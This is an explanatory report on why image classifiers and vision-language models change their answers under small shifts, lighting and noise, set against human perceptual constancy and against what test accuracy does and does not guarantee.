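# Why machine classifiers fail on small changes that people ignore

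## Classifiers, nuisance variation and what "small" means

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Engineers train it on a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. On some standard tests the best classifiers match or beat people. Yet a classifier with an excellent test score may change its answer when the camera moves slightly, the light drops or faint noise enters the picture. People discount most such changes without noticing them. Researchers study this gap under the name robustness.

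In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. When a question permits only two answers, such a model acts as a classifier with two labels. The researchers showed it a photograph and asked whether there were two monarch butterflies in the image, and it answered yes. When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, moving the two columns pushed off one edge to the other, the answer became no. Other small shifts also changed the answer. The probability of "yes" swung widely from one offset to the next rather than staying near even odds. The team had switched off random sampling, so chance does not explain the difference.

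### From a picture to a label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and receive nothing else. These values are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the classifier is a function *f* that assigns a label to every point in that space.

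*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), starts with the simplest useful function. For each label, the function multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score. The scores are *s* = *Wx* + *b*, and the function picks the label with the highest score. The lecture's toy example has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is about 61, so the function picks "dog".

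If the picture showed a cat, these are bad weights, and a loss function measures how bad they are. The usual one turns the scores into probabilities, *p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), and takes −log *p* for the correct label. This loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Fitting means adjusting the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples. A deep neural network stacks many weighted sums with simple non-linear functions between them, and engineers fit its millions of weights in the same way. They then count how many pictures it labels correctly in a set they did not use for fitting.

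This recipe includes nothing about objects, cameras or light. As Li and colleagues point out, every pixel changes when the camera moves, so the new picture is a different point in the space. The loss constrains the classifier's answers at the training examples. Whether the classifier gives a neighbouring point the same label depends on what else the training set contains and on how the engineers designed the function.

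### Invariance, equivariance and tolerance

Nuisance variation is change in the input that leaves the right answer unchanged. For someone naming the animal in a photograph, the angle, the lighting and the animal's position in the frame are usually nuisances. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance for a task as a quantity *n* that affects the image but is independent of the answer *y*, so that learning *n* alone tells an observer nothing about *y*. The paper also proves that any image can be written as *x* = *f*(*y*, *n*), a fixed function of the answer and of all the nuisances, now grouped together as *n*. Here *f* is the function that produces the image, and the classifier's task is to recover *y* from that image.

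Here *T*(*x*) is the picture *x* after some change *T*, such as a shift. A classifier *f* is invariant to *T* if *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), meaning that the output stays the same. It is often more useful at first for the output to change in step with the input, which is called equivariance. A program that draws a box around a face should be equivariant to shifts, so if the picture moves ten pixels to the right, the box should too. An invariant program would report that there is a face but not where it is.

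*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) explains how equivariance can also lead to invariance. Suppose a feature detector, perhaps one for wheels, produces a response *r*(*u*) at every position *u* in the picture, and shifting the picture by δ shifts the responses by δ. The sum of the responses over all positions then stays the same, because it contains the same numbers in different places. A label computed from that sum is invariant to shifts, whatever the detector looks for. The argument needs a response at every position, or at least a response smooth enough to reconstruct from the positions that the network keeps. Practical networks often fail to meet that condition.

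Full invariance is rarely the goal. A handwritten 7 tilted by 15 degrees is still a 7, and a recogniser that copes with such tilts but not with larger ones has tolerance, which is invariance over a limited range of change. Azulay and Weiss use the term "partial invariance" for a different limit, where a recogniser is invariant to shifts only for patterns that resemble its training examples. A classifier that is steady on familiar pictures may therefore have only partial invariance.

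Experimenters measure failures of invariance either as the share of altered copies on which the answer changes or as the share of pictures with at least one such copy. The two figures differ a good deal. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer changed on 6% of the shifted copies, but 17% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed it. For the closed model GPT-4o, on a smaller sample, the figures were 8% and 19%. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found 6.2% and 16.8% for Qwen3-VL-2B, a later and smaller Qwen model, on different pictures.

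The second kind of count rises with the number of copies tried, and it also includes changes caused by randomness in the model. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, altered the exposure of science-question images by 0.45 to 0.65 photographic steps (27% to 36% less light, or 37% to 57% more). They tried fifteen versions of each image. At least one version changed the answer on 9.6% of images for GPT-5.5 and on 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, although both models answered more than nine in ten of the unaltered images correctly. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the light, because GPT-5.5's answers can change even when the image doesn't. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that, on the different task of telling generated portraits from real ones, GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of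 its answers between two identical runs. Trying fifteen versions makes at least one such random change more likely, so the 9.6% is weak evidence that exposure affects GPT-5.5 at all, and the Claude figure probably includes some noise too. The evidence from the two open models is much clearer, because Jung and colleagues ran them without randomness and reproduced a whole batch of 1,040 outputs exactly. The answer changed on 47.6% of images for Qwen3-VL-8B and on 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

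### How far apart two pictures are

So far "small" has meant small to a person. For proofs and optimisation, researchers need a numerical measure, and they commonly use pixel distance. They subtract one picture from the other, value by value, and summarise the list of differences *d* with a norm. The Euclidean norm, √(Σ *d*ᵢ²), is ordinary straight-line distance in 150,528 dimensions. The maximum norm, max |*d*ᵢ|, is the largest single difference.

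Neither measure tracks what people notice or care about. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 8/255, a common size in work on perturbations computed to mislead classifiers, gives a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, and the change is hardly visible. Dimming a picture by 20% moves it much further. If its root-mean-square value is 0.5, its norm is 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, and the distance is a fifth of that, or 38.8. A viewer who compares the two pictures can see the difference but discounts it, as human vision routinely does with lighting (psychologists call this perceptual constancy). On a speed sign so far away that one digit fits into a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, changing all 300 values in the patch by 0.8 is more than enough to turn a 3 into an 8. That raises the limit from 30 to 80, but the distance is 0.8 × √300 ≈ 13.9, close to that of the hardly visible change.

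| Change | Euclidean distance | Maximum norm | To a viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.03 | hardly visible |
| 10 × 10 patch changed by 0.8 | 13.9 | 0.8 | a 3 becomes an 8 |
| Half-black, half-white picture shifted by one pixel | 25.9 | 1 | hardly visible |
| Whole picture dimmed by 20% | 38.8 | at most 0.2 | visible, discounted |

By Euclidean distance, the altered speed limit is about as far from the original as the faint change is, and the harmless dimming is almost three times as far. Any radius large enough to include the dimming also includes the altered sign, so a classifier that kept its answer everywhere inside that radius would misread the sign. The maximum norm happens to put these three cases in a sensible order, but it fails on the shifted picture. Moving the border between the black half and the white half by one column changes 224 pixels from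 one extreme to the other, which is the largest possible change under the maximum norm.

Li and colleagues show their students a similar set of images: a portrait with parts covered, the same portrait shifted by one pixel, and a tinted copy, all at equal pixel distance from the original. They use it to explain why nobody classifies pictures by finding the training image with the smallest pixel distance. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds the converse, that removing a few important edges can change what people see while barely changing the norm.

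In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how much a photograph must change before people notice. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time, on the scale of 0 to 255, until they could just notice it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed the attention checks. When every value in the panda photograph moved towards mid-grey, the median participant stopped at 9.5 steps, which fits the claim that 8/255 is hardly visible. The claim does not hold for every pattern, because with a noise-like pattern computed to mislead a classifier, the median distance on the same photograph works out at only about 4 steps per value. Participants could also flip back to the original, which makes a change easier to notice than it is in a single picture.

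The study rules out the whole family of *p*-norms, (Σ |*d*ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*), including the two in the table. In this family, *p* = 2 gives the Euclidean norm, and the maximum norm is the limit as *p* grows. If a change moves *s* values by *a* steps each, its *p*-norm is *a* × *s*^(1/*p*). So if any *p*-norm were the right measure, two changes with the same *s* should become noticeable at the same *a*. Sen and colleagues tested this by changing the red value of 288 pixels in the cat photograph. The median participant needed 62 steps to notice the change when the pixels were scattered at random, but only 37 when they were around the eyes. On the panda, participants noticed a changed square in the middle at 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though the second change is larger by every norm in the family. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made it easier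 to notice.

Of the measures tested, *p* = 3 fit best, but it still left a lot of variation unexplained. Pixel norms have stayed in use partly out of habit. Sen and colleagues found that 27 of the 32 papers they reviewed used pixel norms for attacks, and judged that half of those did so because earlier papers had. A better reason is that norms are easy to compute and to bound, and a guarantee that holds for every change within a stated radius is useful even if the radius corresponds poorly to what people see.

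Pixel distance is a poor guide to which changes alter a model's answer, too. Wani and colleagues laid boxes of identical size and position over pictures and varied only their contents. Empty boxes changed 4.3% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers, boxes with random letters changed 6.4%, and boxes with a message such as "Answer is X" changed 19.2%. In the networks Jung and colleagues examined, mild changes that flipped an answer moved the internal values about as far, on average, as mild changes that did not (15.2 against 15.6), but in a different direction.

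### Nuisance for which task?

A variation is a nuisance only if it leaves the right answer unchanged, so the same change can be a nuisance for one class and not for another. A 4 turned upside down is still a 4, but a 6 becomes a 9. A single rotation tolerance for all ten digits will therefore be too narrow for some or too wide for others. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) describes a method that learns a separate range of rotation for each class. It learned wide ranges for 0, 1 and 8, while an earlier method with one shared range had lost accuracy because that range was too wide for 6 and 9. Shifting an image can also change the right answer when part of a digit leaves the frame. For a dataset of house numbers, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) left rotated and horizontally shifted copies out of training, the latter because an 8 pushed halfway out of the picture looks like a 3.

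The 6 and the 9 also show a gap in the statistical definition. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) used handwritten digits turned to random angles, each with its original label. The angle is then independent of the label, so the statistical definition counts it as a nuisance that a recogniser may discard, but a recogniser that discards it cannot tell 6 from 9. The paper's method sorted those two digits poorly, and its accuracy rose markedly once the experimenters removed the 9s. *Visual Representations* (2014) points out that a deformation that carries no information about the answer by itself would still be informative to someone who had measured it. A reader who is told that the digit has been given a half turn knows which digit it was. The plainer definition, a change that leaves the right answer the same, handles this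 case better because a half turn changes what a reader of the page should say.

A variation that is a nuisance in one task can be what another task measures. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) rotated photographs of 30 people's faces by up to 90 degrees either way and trained a network to predict the angle. The network also learned what range of rotations to ignore, and that range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree. The same rotations would have been a nuisance if the task had been to identify the person.

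Whether colour is a nuisance on the road also depends on the task. A system that looks for cars should disregard whether a car is red or green, but the colour of a traffic light determines whether to stop or drive on. One camera image has to serve both purposes, so the designer cannot make the system safer by removing colour at the start. The system has to keep the colour and disregard it only when looking for cars. With vision-language models, the task can change from one question to the next. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that rotating a picture may alter the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" but should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?". *Visual Representations* concludes more generally that when nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data.

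Invariance alone does not make a classifier good. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is invariant to shifts, dimming, rotation and noise, and would have had zero flips in every count above. Detecting this kind of failure requires pictures that differ very little but have different correct answers. *VisualFLIP* (2026) is a collection of such pairs, each with the same question and the smallest edit its makers could manage. In one type of pair, the edit reorients the mirror line in a puzzle. The objects may stay the same, but the rule that connects them to the answer changes, so a model that repeats its first answer is wrong.

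## How stable human vision is, and where it gives way

Surfaces and objects look much the same to people even when the light reaching the eye from them changes. This is called perceptual constancy. Colour constancy, one form of it, keeps a green apple looking green at midday and at sunset, although the light at sunset is much redder. Lightness constancy does the same for shades of grey. Coal reflects about 5% of the light that falls on it, and white paper about 90%. If sunlight is a hundred times stronger than the light from a desk lamp, coal in sunlight sends the eye more than five times as much light as paper under the lamp, yet the coal still looks black and the paper white.

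Size constancy keeps an object's apparent size stable when its distance changes. A friend who walks from five metres away to ten does not seem to shrink, although the image in the viewer's eye shrinks to half its height. Shape constancy does the same for shape when the viewing angle changes, so a door that swings open still looks rectangular although its image is a trapezium. The viewer can usually also tell that the friend is further off and the door ajar. Constancy therefore requires the visual system only to separate the viewing conditions from the object, not to discard information about them.

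### Dividing out the light

In a simple model of colour, a light has a strength in red, green and blue, and a surface reflects a fixed fraction of each. For each colour, the signal that reaches the eye is the light's strength multiplied by the fraction reflected. A surface that reflects (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) produces a signal of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) under white light of strength (1, 1, 1). Under a reddish light of strength (1.0, 0.7, 0.4), the same surface produces (0.6, 0.21, 0.04), which has 30% less green and 60% less blue.

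The signal from a surface is not enough to determine its reflectance, because the signal has three values but depends on six unknowns, three for the surface and three for the light. A white patch in the same scene provides the other three values. The patch reflects all the light that falls on it, so its signal equals the light, and dividing the surface's signal by the patch's gives the surface's reflectance.

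| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the surface under reddish light | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Signal from the white patch | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| First row divided by second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The rule assumes that the patch is white. If it is cream paper that reflects (1.0, 0.9, 0.6), the division gives about (0.6, 0.33, 0.17), and the surface comes out too blue. The rule also assumes that the same light falls on the patch and the surface. If only the surface is in shade, at half strength, the result is (0.3, 0.15, 0.05), as if the surface reflected half as much light. Under a lamp that emits no blue, the blue channel becomes zero divided by zero. The strength of real light also varies across wavelengths, so two fabrics can match under one lamp and differ under another, and no arithmetic on three numbers can correct for this.

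Human vision does something similar, though less neatly. The colour-sensitive cells of the eye adjust their sensitivity to the prevailing light, which does part of the division, and comparisons across the scene contribute more. Edwin Land demonstrated these comparisons with a display of many coloured patches lit by separate red, green and blue projectors. He measured the red, green and blue light coming from a white patch, then adjusted the projectors until a green patch sent the eye the same amounts. Observers still saw it as green. The adjustment had changed the light from all the other patches too, so the green patch kept its relation to its neighbours.

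When a scene gives little information about the light, people can disagree about the colours they see. In a photograph that spread online in 2015, some people saw a dress as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. The usual explanation is that they made different assumptions about the light. Suppose a patch of the cloth has the signal (0.50, 0.55, 0.70), a pale blue, and the viewer estimates the cloth's colour by dividing that signal by the assumed light. A viewer who assumes bluish shade, at (0.60, 0.66, 0.84), gets 0.83 in every channel, which is nearly white. A viewer who assumes yellowish light, at (1.0, 0.9, 0.7), gets (0.5, 0.61, 1.0), a strong blue. The real dress was blue and black, but the division alone can't show which answer is right.

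Constancy is weak for gloss. A shiny surface looks glossy because it reflects its surroundings, so the same ball can look glossier under a few small lamps, which produce sharp highlights, than under an overcast sky. Dividing by a value taken from a single patch elsewhere in the scene can't correct for the lighting, because the reflections depend on the ball's shape and everything around it.

### Parts or stored views

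A change of viewing angle is harder to correct for than a change of light. When someone walks round a chair, some surfaces come into view, others disappear, and the outline changes. From the 1980s on, psychologists argued about what people must store in memory to recognise the chair despite these changes.

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people remember objects as arrangements of simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. About 36 of these solids, which Biederman named geons, would be enough, much as about 44 speech sounds are enough for all English words. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc on top makes a pail. The visual system would first extract the edges in the image, then divide the object where its outline turns sharply inwards, and identify each piece by whether its edges are straight or curved, and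 whether they are parallel, symmetrical, in line with one another or meet at a point.

Biederman chose these properties because they survive a change of viewing angle. The edges of a brick look straight from almost any viewpoint, and a curved edge looks straight only from an accidental one. Lengths and angles, which Biederman calls metric properties, appear to change as the viewer moves. Tarr, Williams and colleagues (1998) argue against the theory in *Three-dimensional object recognition is viewpoint dependent*, but grant that this stability is its attraction. The theory predicts that people recognize an object just as quickly and accurately from a new viewpoint, as long as the same parts remain visible. The prediction does not cover turning a picture upside down, because that disturbs relations such as "above", as Peissig and Tarr (2007) note in *Visual Object Recognition*.

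Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff defended the rival idea that people store particular views and match new images to them. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, describe a model that does this without any solid model in memory. It treats an image as a list *x* of the positions of features such as corners. For an object with stored views *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the model computes

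*F*(*x*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ exp(−‖*x* − *v*ᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

and recognises the object if *F* exceeds a threshold. Here *c*ᵢ is a weight and σ sets how quickly the response fades. Each term is largest when the new image coincides with a stored view. An image that falls between two stored views gets support from both, so the model should do better there than on an image equally far from only one of them.

Some early evidence that people recognise objects from stored views came from everyday objects. Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name a line drawing the further it was turned from upright, but Peissig and Tarr point out that the effect was small and faded quickly with repetition. People may also have stored so many views of familiar objects that they would recognise them equally well from any angle. Tarr and Steven Pinker therefore taught volunteers to name unfamiliar shapes, built from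 similar parts, from a single angle. At first the volunteers became slower and less accurate the further a shape was turned. Practice at a few angles removed nearly all of the difference, either because the volunteers had stored more views or because they had learned a description that works from any angle. Tarr and Pinker then showed the shapes at new angles. Times and errors rose again with the distance from the nearest practised angle, about as steeply as at the start, which suggests that practice had added views.

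Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman tested the prediction about in-between views. Their volunteers watched a bent-wire object rock back and forth around two viewpoints 75 degrees apart on a horizontal circle, then judged whether single still pictures showed that object or a similar one. They erred on 9.4% of views between the two viewpoints, 17.8% of views further round the same circle and 26.9% of views on a perpendicular circle. If people stored a complete three-dimensional model of the object, there would be no reason to expect this order. When the two viewpoints lay on a vertical circle, however, the corresponding error rates were 17.9%, 35.1% and 21.7%. The view model can fit this result if horizontal and vertical turns have different weights, but the simple version above would not have predicted it. Missing depth information explained only part of the difficulty. In a related experiment, adding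 depth by showing each eye its own picture cut errors from 14.0% to 8.1%, but errors still depended on the angle.

Biederman (2001), in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, objected that bent wires differ from one another only in their lengths and angles, and so lack the information people normally use. Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein had replaced the middle segment of each of ten such wires with a different geon. This reduced the delay caused by rotation to one second per 5,000 degrees, or 18 milliseconds for a quarter turn. Biederman and Moshe Bar then asked volunteers whether pairs of unfamiliar two-part objects were the same. Some pairs differed in a metric property, such as the length of a cylinder, and others in a nonaccidental one, such as whether an axis was straight or curved. They had made the two kinds of difference equally easy to spot when the objects faced the same way. Turning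 one object by an average of 57 degrees raised the error rate by 2 percentage points for nonaccidental differences and by 44 points for metric ones, on which the volunteers then did worse than chance.

The case that people recognise objects by their parts is strong here, but it does not establish full invariance to viewpoint. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (1997) reports two experiments that met all three conditions under which Biederman and Gerhardstein had predicted invariance. People still became slower and less accurate as the angle of rotation grew, in both naming and matching. Biederman replied that such studies often failed to show the distinguishing part clearly enough. Matching tasks can also exaggerate the effect of rotation, because two identical pictures in the same place cause no flicker, so people can quickly answer "same" without recognising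 anything. Shifting the second picture on every trial greatly reduced the apparent effect. Biederman accepted, however, that rotation often still has a small effect even when the objects have different parts.

Part of the disagreement was over which task is typical. In *Visual Object Recognition*, Tarr and Vuong describe two conflicting goals. A recogniser must treat different bears as bears but also tell a grizzly from a brown bear. Coarse parts work well for the first goal but can miss details the second requires. Biederman thought that people rarely need metric detail even for fine distinctions, since a square table can be told from a round one by its edges. Bülthoff and Tarr gave more weight to cases such as individual faces, which all have similar parts.

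*Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow, 2023) describes an "overwhelming consensus" that recognition depends partly on viewpoint, and that the degree varies with the task and the objects. The experiments used computer models of 100 everyday objects, tipped forwards or backwards in steps of 60 degrees. Volunteers saw a word and then judged whether the object matched it. They were right 95% of the time with colour pictures and 90% with grey ones, but odd angles made them slower and less accurate. In a further experiment with 32 volunteers, the angle mattered less when the background suited the object, such as a kitchen for a cup. Outside the laboratory, then, people probably recognise objects at odd angles partly from the surroundings, not just from the object's shape.

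### How the brain separates object from view

Neither theory explains how nerve cells turn the light in the eye into parts or views. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the task geometrically. Like a digital picture, a glimpse is a point in a space of many dimensions, here one for each of the roughly one million cells that carry signals out of the eye. As a face turns or comes closer, its point moves over a curved surface called the object's manifold. Another face has its own manifold. The two need not touch, but they are crumpled together like two sheets of paper, so a linear classifier, the weighted sum described earlier, cannot separate them with its flat boundary.

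Suppose a single measurement *x* ranges from −2 to −1 when face A is turned left and from 1 to 2 when it is turned right, while face B gives values from −0.5 to 0.5. No single cut-off on *x* separates A from B. If a later stage computes *x*², A gives at least 1 and B at most 0.25, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates them. The original *x* already contained the information needed to tell the faces apart, but a single cut-off could not use it. If the later stage also keeps *x*, its sign still shows which way A is turned.

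DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain does this gradually, along a series of areas from V1 at the back of the head through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Using recordings from that last area, simple linear classifiers could identify an object's category within 300 milliseconds of its appearance. Individual cells there tolerate some change in position, size, angle and lighting. They don't need to be fully invariant, because the population as a whole can carry identity and angle in separable form. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (2015) reports that the cells' tolerance for a new view depends on the object's structure, which agrees with the human results on wires and geons. The recordings support the claim about what the brain achieves, but explanations of how it does so were still speculative when DiCarlo and Cox wrote.

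### How early it develops

People might tolerate degraded pictures simply because they have spent years seeing things badly lit, half hidden or out of focus. If so, young children should do much worse than adults on such pictures. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five neural networks. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to limit further processing, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a knife or a bicycle. One group saw grey pictures in which 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels had been turned black or white. A second group saw pictures with one of four levels of warping.

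The 4- to 6-year-olds scored lower than adults even on undistorted pictures, largely because of a few categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, against 97% for adults, but came close to adults on aeroplanes. Relative to their score on clean pictures, their accuracy fell with noise about as much as the adults' did, and nearly the same was true of warping. A relative score can make a weak observer look more robust than they are, since someone who always guesses loses no accuracy when the picture gets worse. Huber and colleagues therefore also compared absolute accuracy on the more distorted pictures, where the youngest children still beat the two networks trained on about 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion pictures did far better, sometimes better than adults.

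To compare how much children and networks had seen, the researchers estimated that a child's eyes come to rest on something about two and a half to three times a second. If each pause counts as a new picture, a 13- to 15-year-old has seen about 779 million. The network that matched this age group, at roughly 65% correct on the distorted pictures, had processed 7.2 billion in training, counting repeats. The true gap is probably wider, because successive pauses often show nearly the same scene. But the estimate is rough, and by one way of counting, the network trained on 14 million pictures needed no more pictures than a child of six or seven.

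The children also resembled adults in recognising objects mainly by their outlines. A third group saw pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people of any age named one of the two objects, they chose the one shown in outline 88 to 97% of the time, more often than any of the networks did.

Huber and colleagues then measured error consistency, which is how much more two observers err on the same pictures than chance would produce. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree by chance, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pictures. The measure, κ, is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, here 32 percentage points. On noisy pictures, κ averaged 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and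 networks. For observers who are each right 80% of the time, those values would mean agreeing on about 80% and 72% of pictures, respectively.

These results are evidence against the idea that human vision is robust simply because people have seen more. They do not show that robustness is inborn, because a four-year-old has already seen a great deal. Children's experience also differs in kind from a network's, because children move, touch things and choose where to look. Other researchers have trained networks on video from head-mounted cameras to test whether that difference matters. The adult benchmark is also limited, because each experiment included only three adults.

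### Where recognition gives way

Adults in that study lost accuracy only moderately as the noise increased, but turning a picture of a face upside down can impair recognition far more. It also harms recognition of faces more than of houses or aeroplanes. People even miss large changes to upside-down faces. If someone turns the eyes and mouth of a portrait upside down within the face, the result looks grotesque upright but almost normal when the whole portrait is upside down. Biederman's distinction suggests that this happens partly because all faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, so telling them apart depends on metric detail, which people handle badly after a rotation.

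Some judgements about objects take longer the further the objects are rotated. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of angular objects made of cubes and asked whether the two objects were the same or mirror images. The time to answer "same" rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second when they had the same orientation to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. People seemed to turn one object in their minds at 50 to 60 degrees per second, which Shepard called mental rotation.

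Tarr and Pinker at first thought that people recognise a turned shape by mentally rotating it, as they do when judging mirror images, because response times in the two tasks were so similar. Brain scans later counted against this. Peissig and Tarr report that the angle affected activity in different brain areas in the two tasks, although response times were nearly identical. *The roles of symmetry and elongation in developing reference frames* (2024) still disputes the view that mental rotation serves only to tell an object from its mirror image.

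*Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition in rats* (2015) observes that even human vision virtually never achieves perfect invariance. People have what this report earlier defined as tolerance. They can recognize objects across wide ranges of light, distance and angle, and the width of each range depends on the object, the task and what else is in view.

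## What a low test error promises and what it leaves open

Engineers do not usually train classifiers to tolerate small changes that people ignore. They choose the rule with the lowest average error on a sample of labelled pictures, and hope its average error on new pictures from the same source will also be low.

The source is a probability distribution over pairs of a picture *x* and its right label *y*. The expected error of a classifier *f* is the chance that it mislabels a pair drawn from that source:

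*E*(*f*) = P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*)

Nobody can compute a classifier's true error, because nobody has the whole distribution of pictures. The error on the training sample is a poor substitute, since a classifier that merely memorised the sample would make no mistakes on it. Engineers therefore count mistakes on a test set of pictures that they did not use for training.

If a classifier labels 90% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 0.6 points, so the expected accuracy on new pictures from the same source is probably between 89.4% and 90.6%. This calculation works for any classifier, however complicated, without knowledge of how it works. The test pictures must be independent draws from the source, and nobody may have used them to choose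 the classifier. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution.

### Average and worst case

Average accuracy over a set of pictures does not measure how a classifier handles small changes to any one of them. Suppose every picture has 100 equally likely harmless variants, such as small shifts or slight changes of exposure, and a classifier gets exactly one variant of each picture wrong. Its average accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly under every permitted change, is 0%.

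A second classifier gets all 100 variants wrong for one picture in a hundred and makes no other mistakes. Its average accuracy is also 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is 99% too. Testing on one random variant of each picture cannot distinguish these two classifiers, however many pictures are used.

Average accuracy limits worst-case error, because the share of pictures with at least one misclassified variant can't exceed the number of variants times the average error. But this limit is rarely useful. With 100 variants and an average error of 1%, the limit is 100%. Shifts of up to 16 pixels in either direction along both axes give 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and ten brightness levels at each position make 10,890 variants. With that many variants, guaranteeing 99% worst-case accuracy from the average alone would require an average error below one in a million. Confirming that with 95% confidence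 would take more than three million test pictures without a single mistake.

Real models fall between the two extremes. For most pictures in the shift experiment by Rosenfeld and colleagues, no shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, and for the rest, about a third of the shifts did.

Average accuracy is the right measure if variants turn up at random and each error does equal harm, and by that measure the two classifiers above are equally good. Worst-case accuracy matters when somebody can choose the variant, or when a single error in a long series is enough to cause harm. But worst-case accuracy can also be misleading. If a camera films a road sign for 100 frames and each frame is a different variant, a majority vote over the frames would correct every mistake of the first classifier, even though its worst-case accuracy is 0%. The vote would correct none of the second classifier's mistakes.

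### When the source changes

The test-set guarantee also stops holding when the pictures come from a different source. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of pictures taken in clear weather and 20% of those taken in snow. If snow makes up 1% of the source, its expected accuracy is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 20 = 94.25%, and a test set from that source will show about that figure. In a winter when half the pictures are taken in snow, accuracy falls to 57.5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A difference like this between the training inputs and later ones is called distribution shift. It can also introduce conditions that the source never contained, in which the old test didn't measure accuracy.

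Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and networks classify degraded pictures. They degraded the pictures in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and several kinds of noise, and collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory. People chose from 16 categories, in a procedure much like the one Huber and colleagues later used with children. Three well-known networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when the colours changed. People did better on all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by a wide margin for blur and noise.

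The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures, and these networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on. At one level of uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, people recognised about 46% of the pictures, and networks trained on that noise recognised more than 70%. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people, but a network trained on either kind was close to chance on the other.

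More variety in training did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight conditions each, leaving out one of the two noises. Both networks did well on the conditions they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing would give 6.25%. Good performance on eight kinds of distortion therefore need not carry over to a ninth, although the experiment used one network design and a fairly small training set, so larger models may behave differently.

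Artificial noise obviously changes the source of the test images, but Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep the source the same in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and for years it was the main test of image classifiers. The researchers built a new test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded in about the same years. They then paid online workers to select the pictures that showed the named object, using instructions close to the originals.

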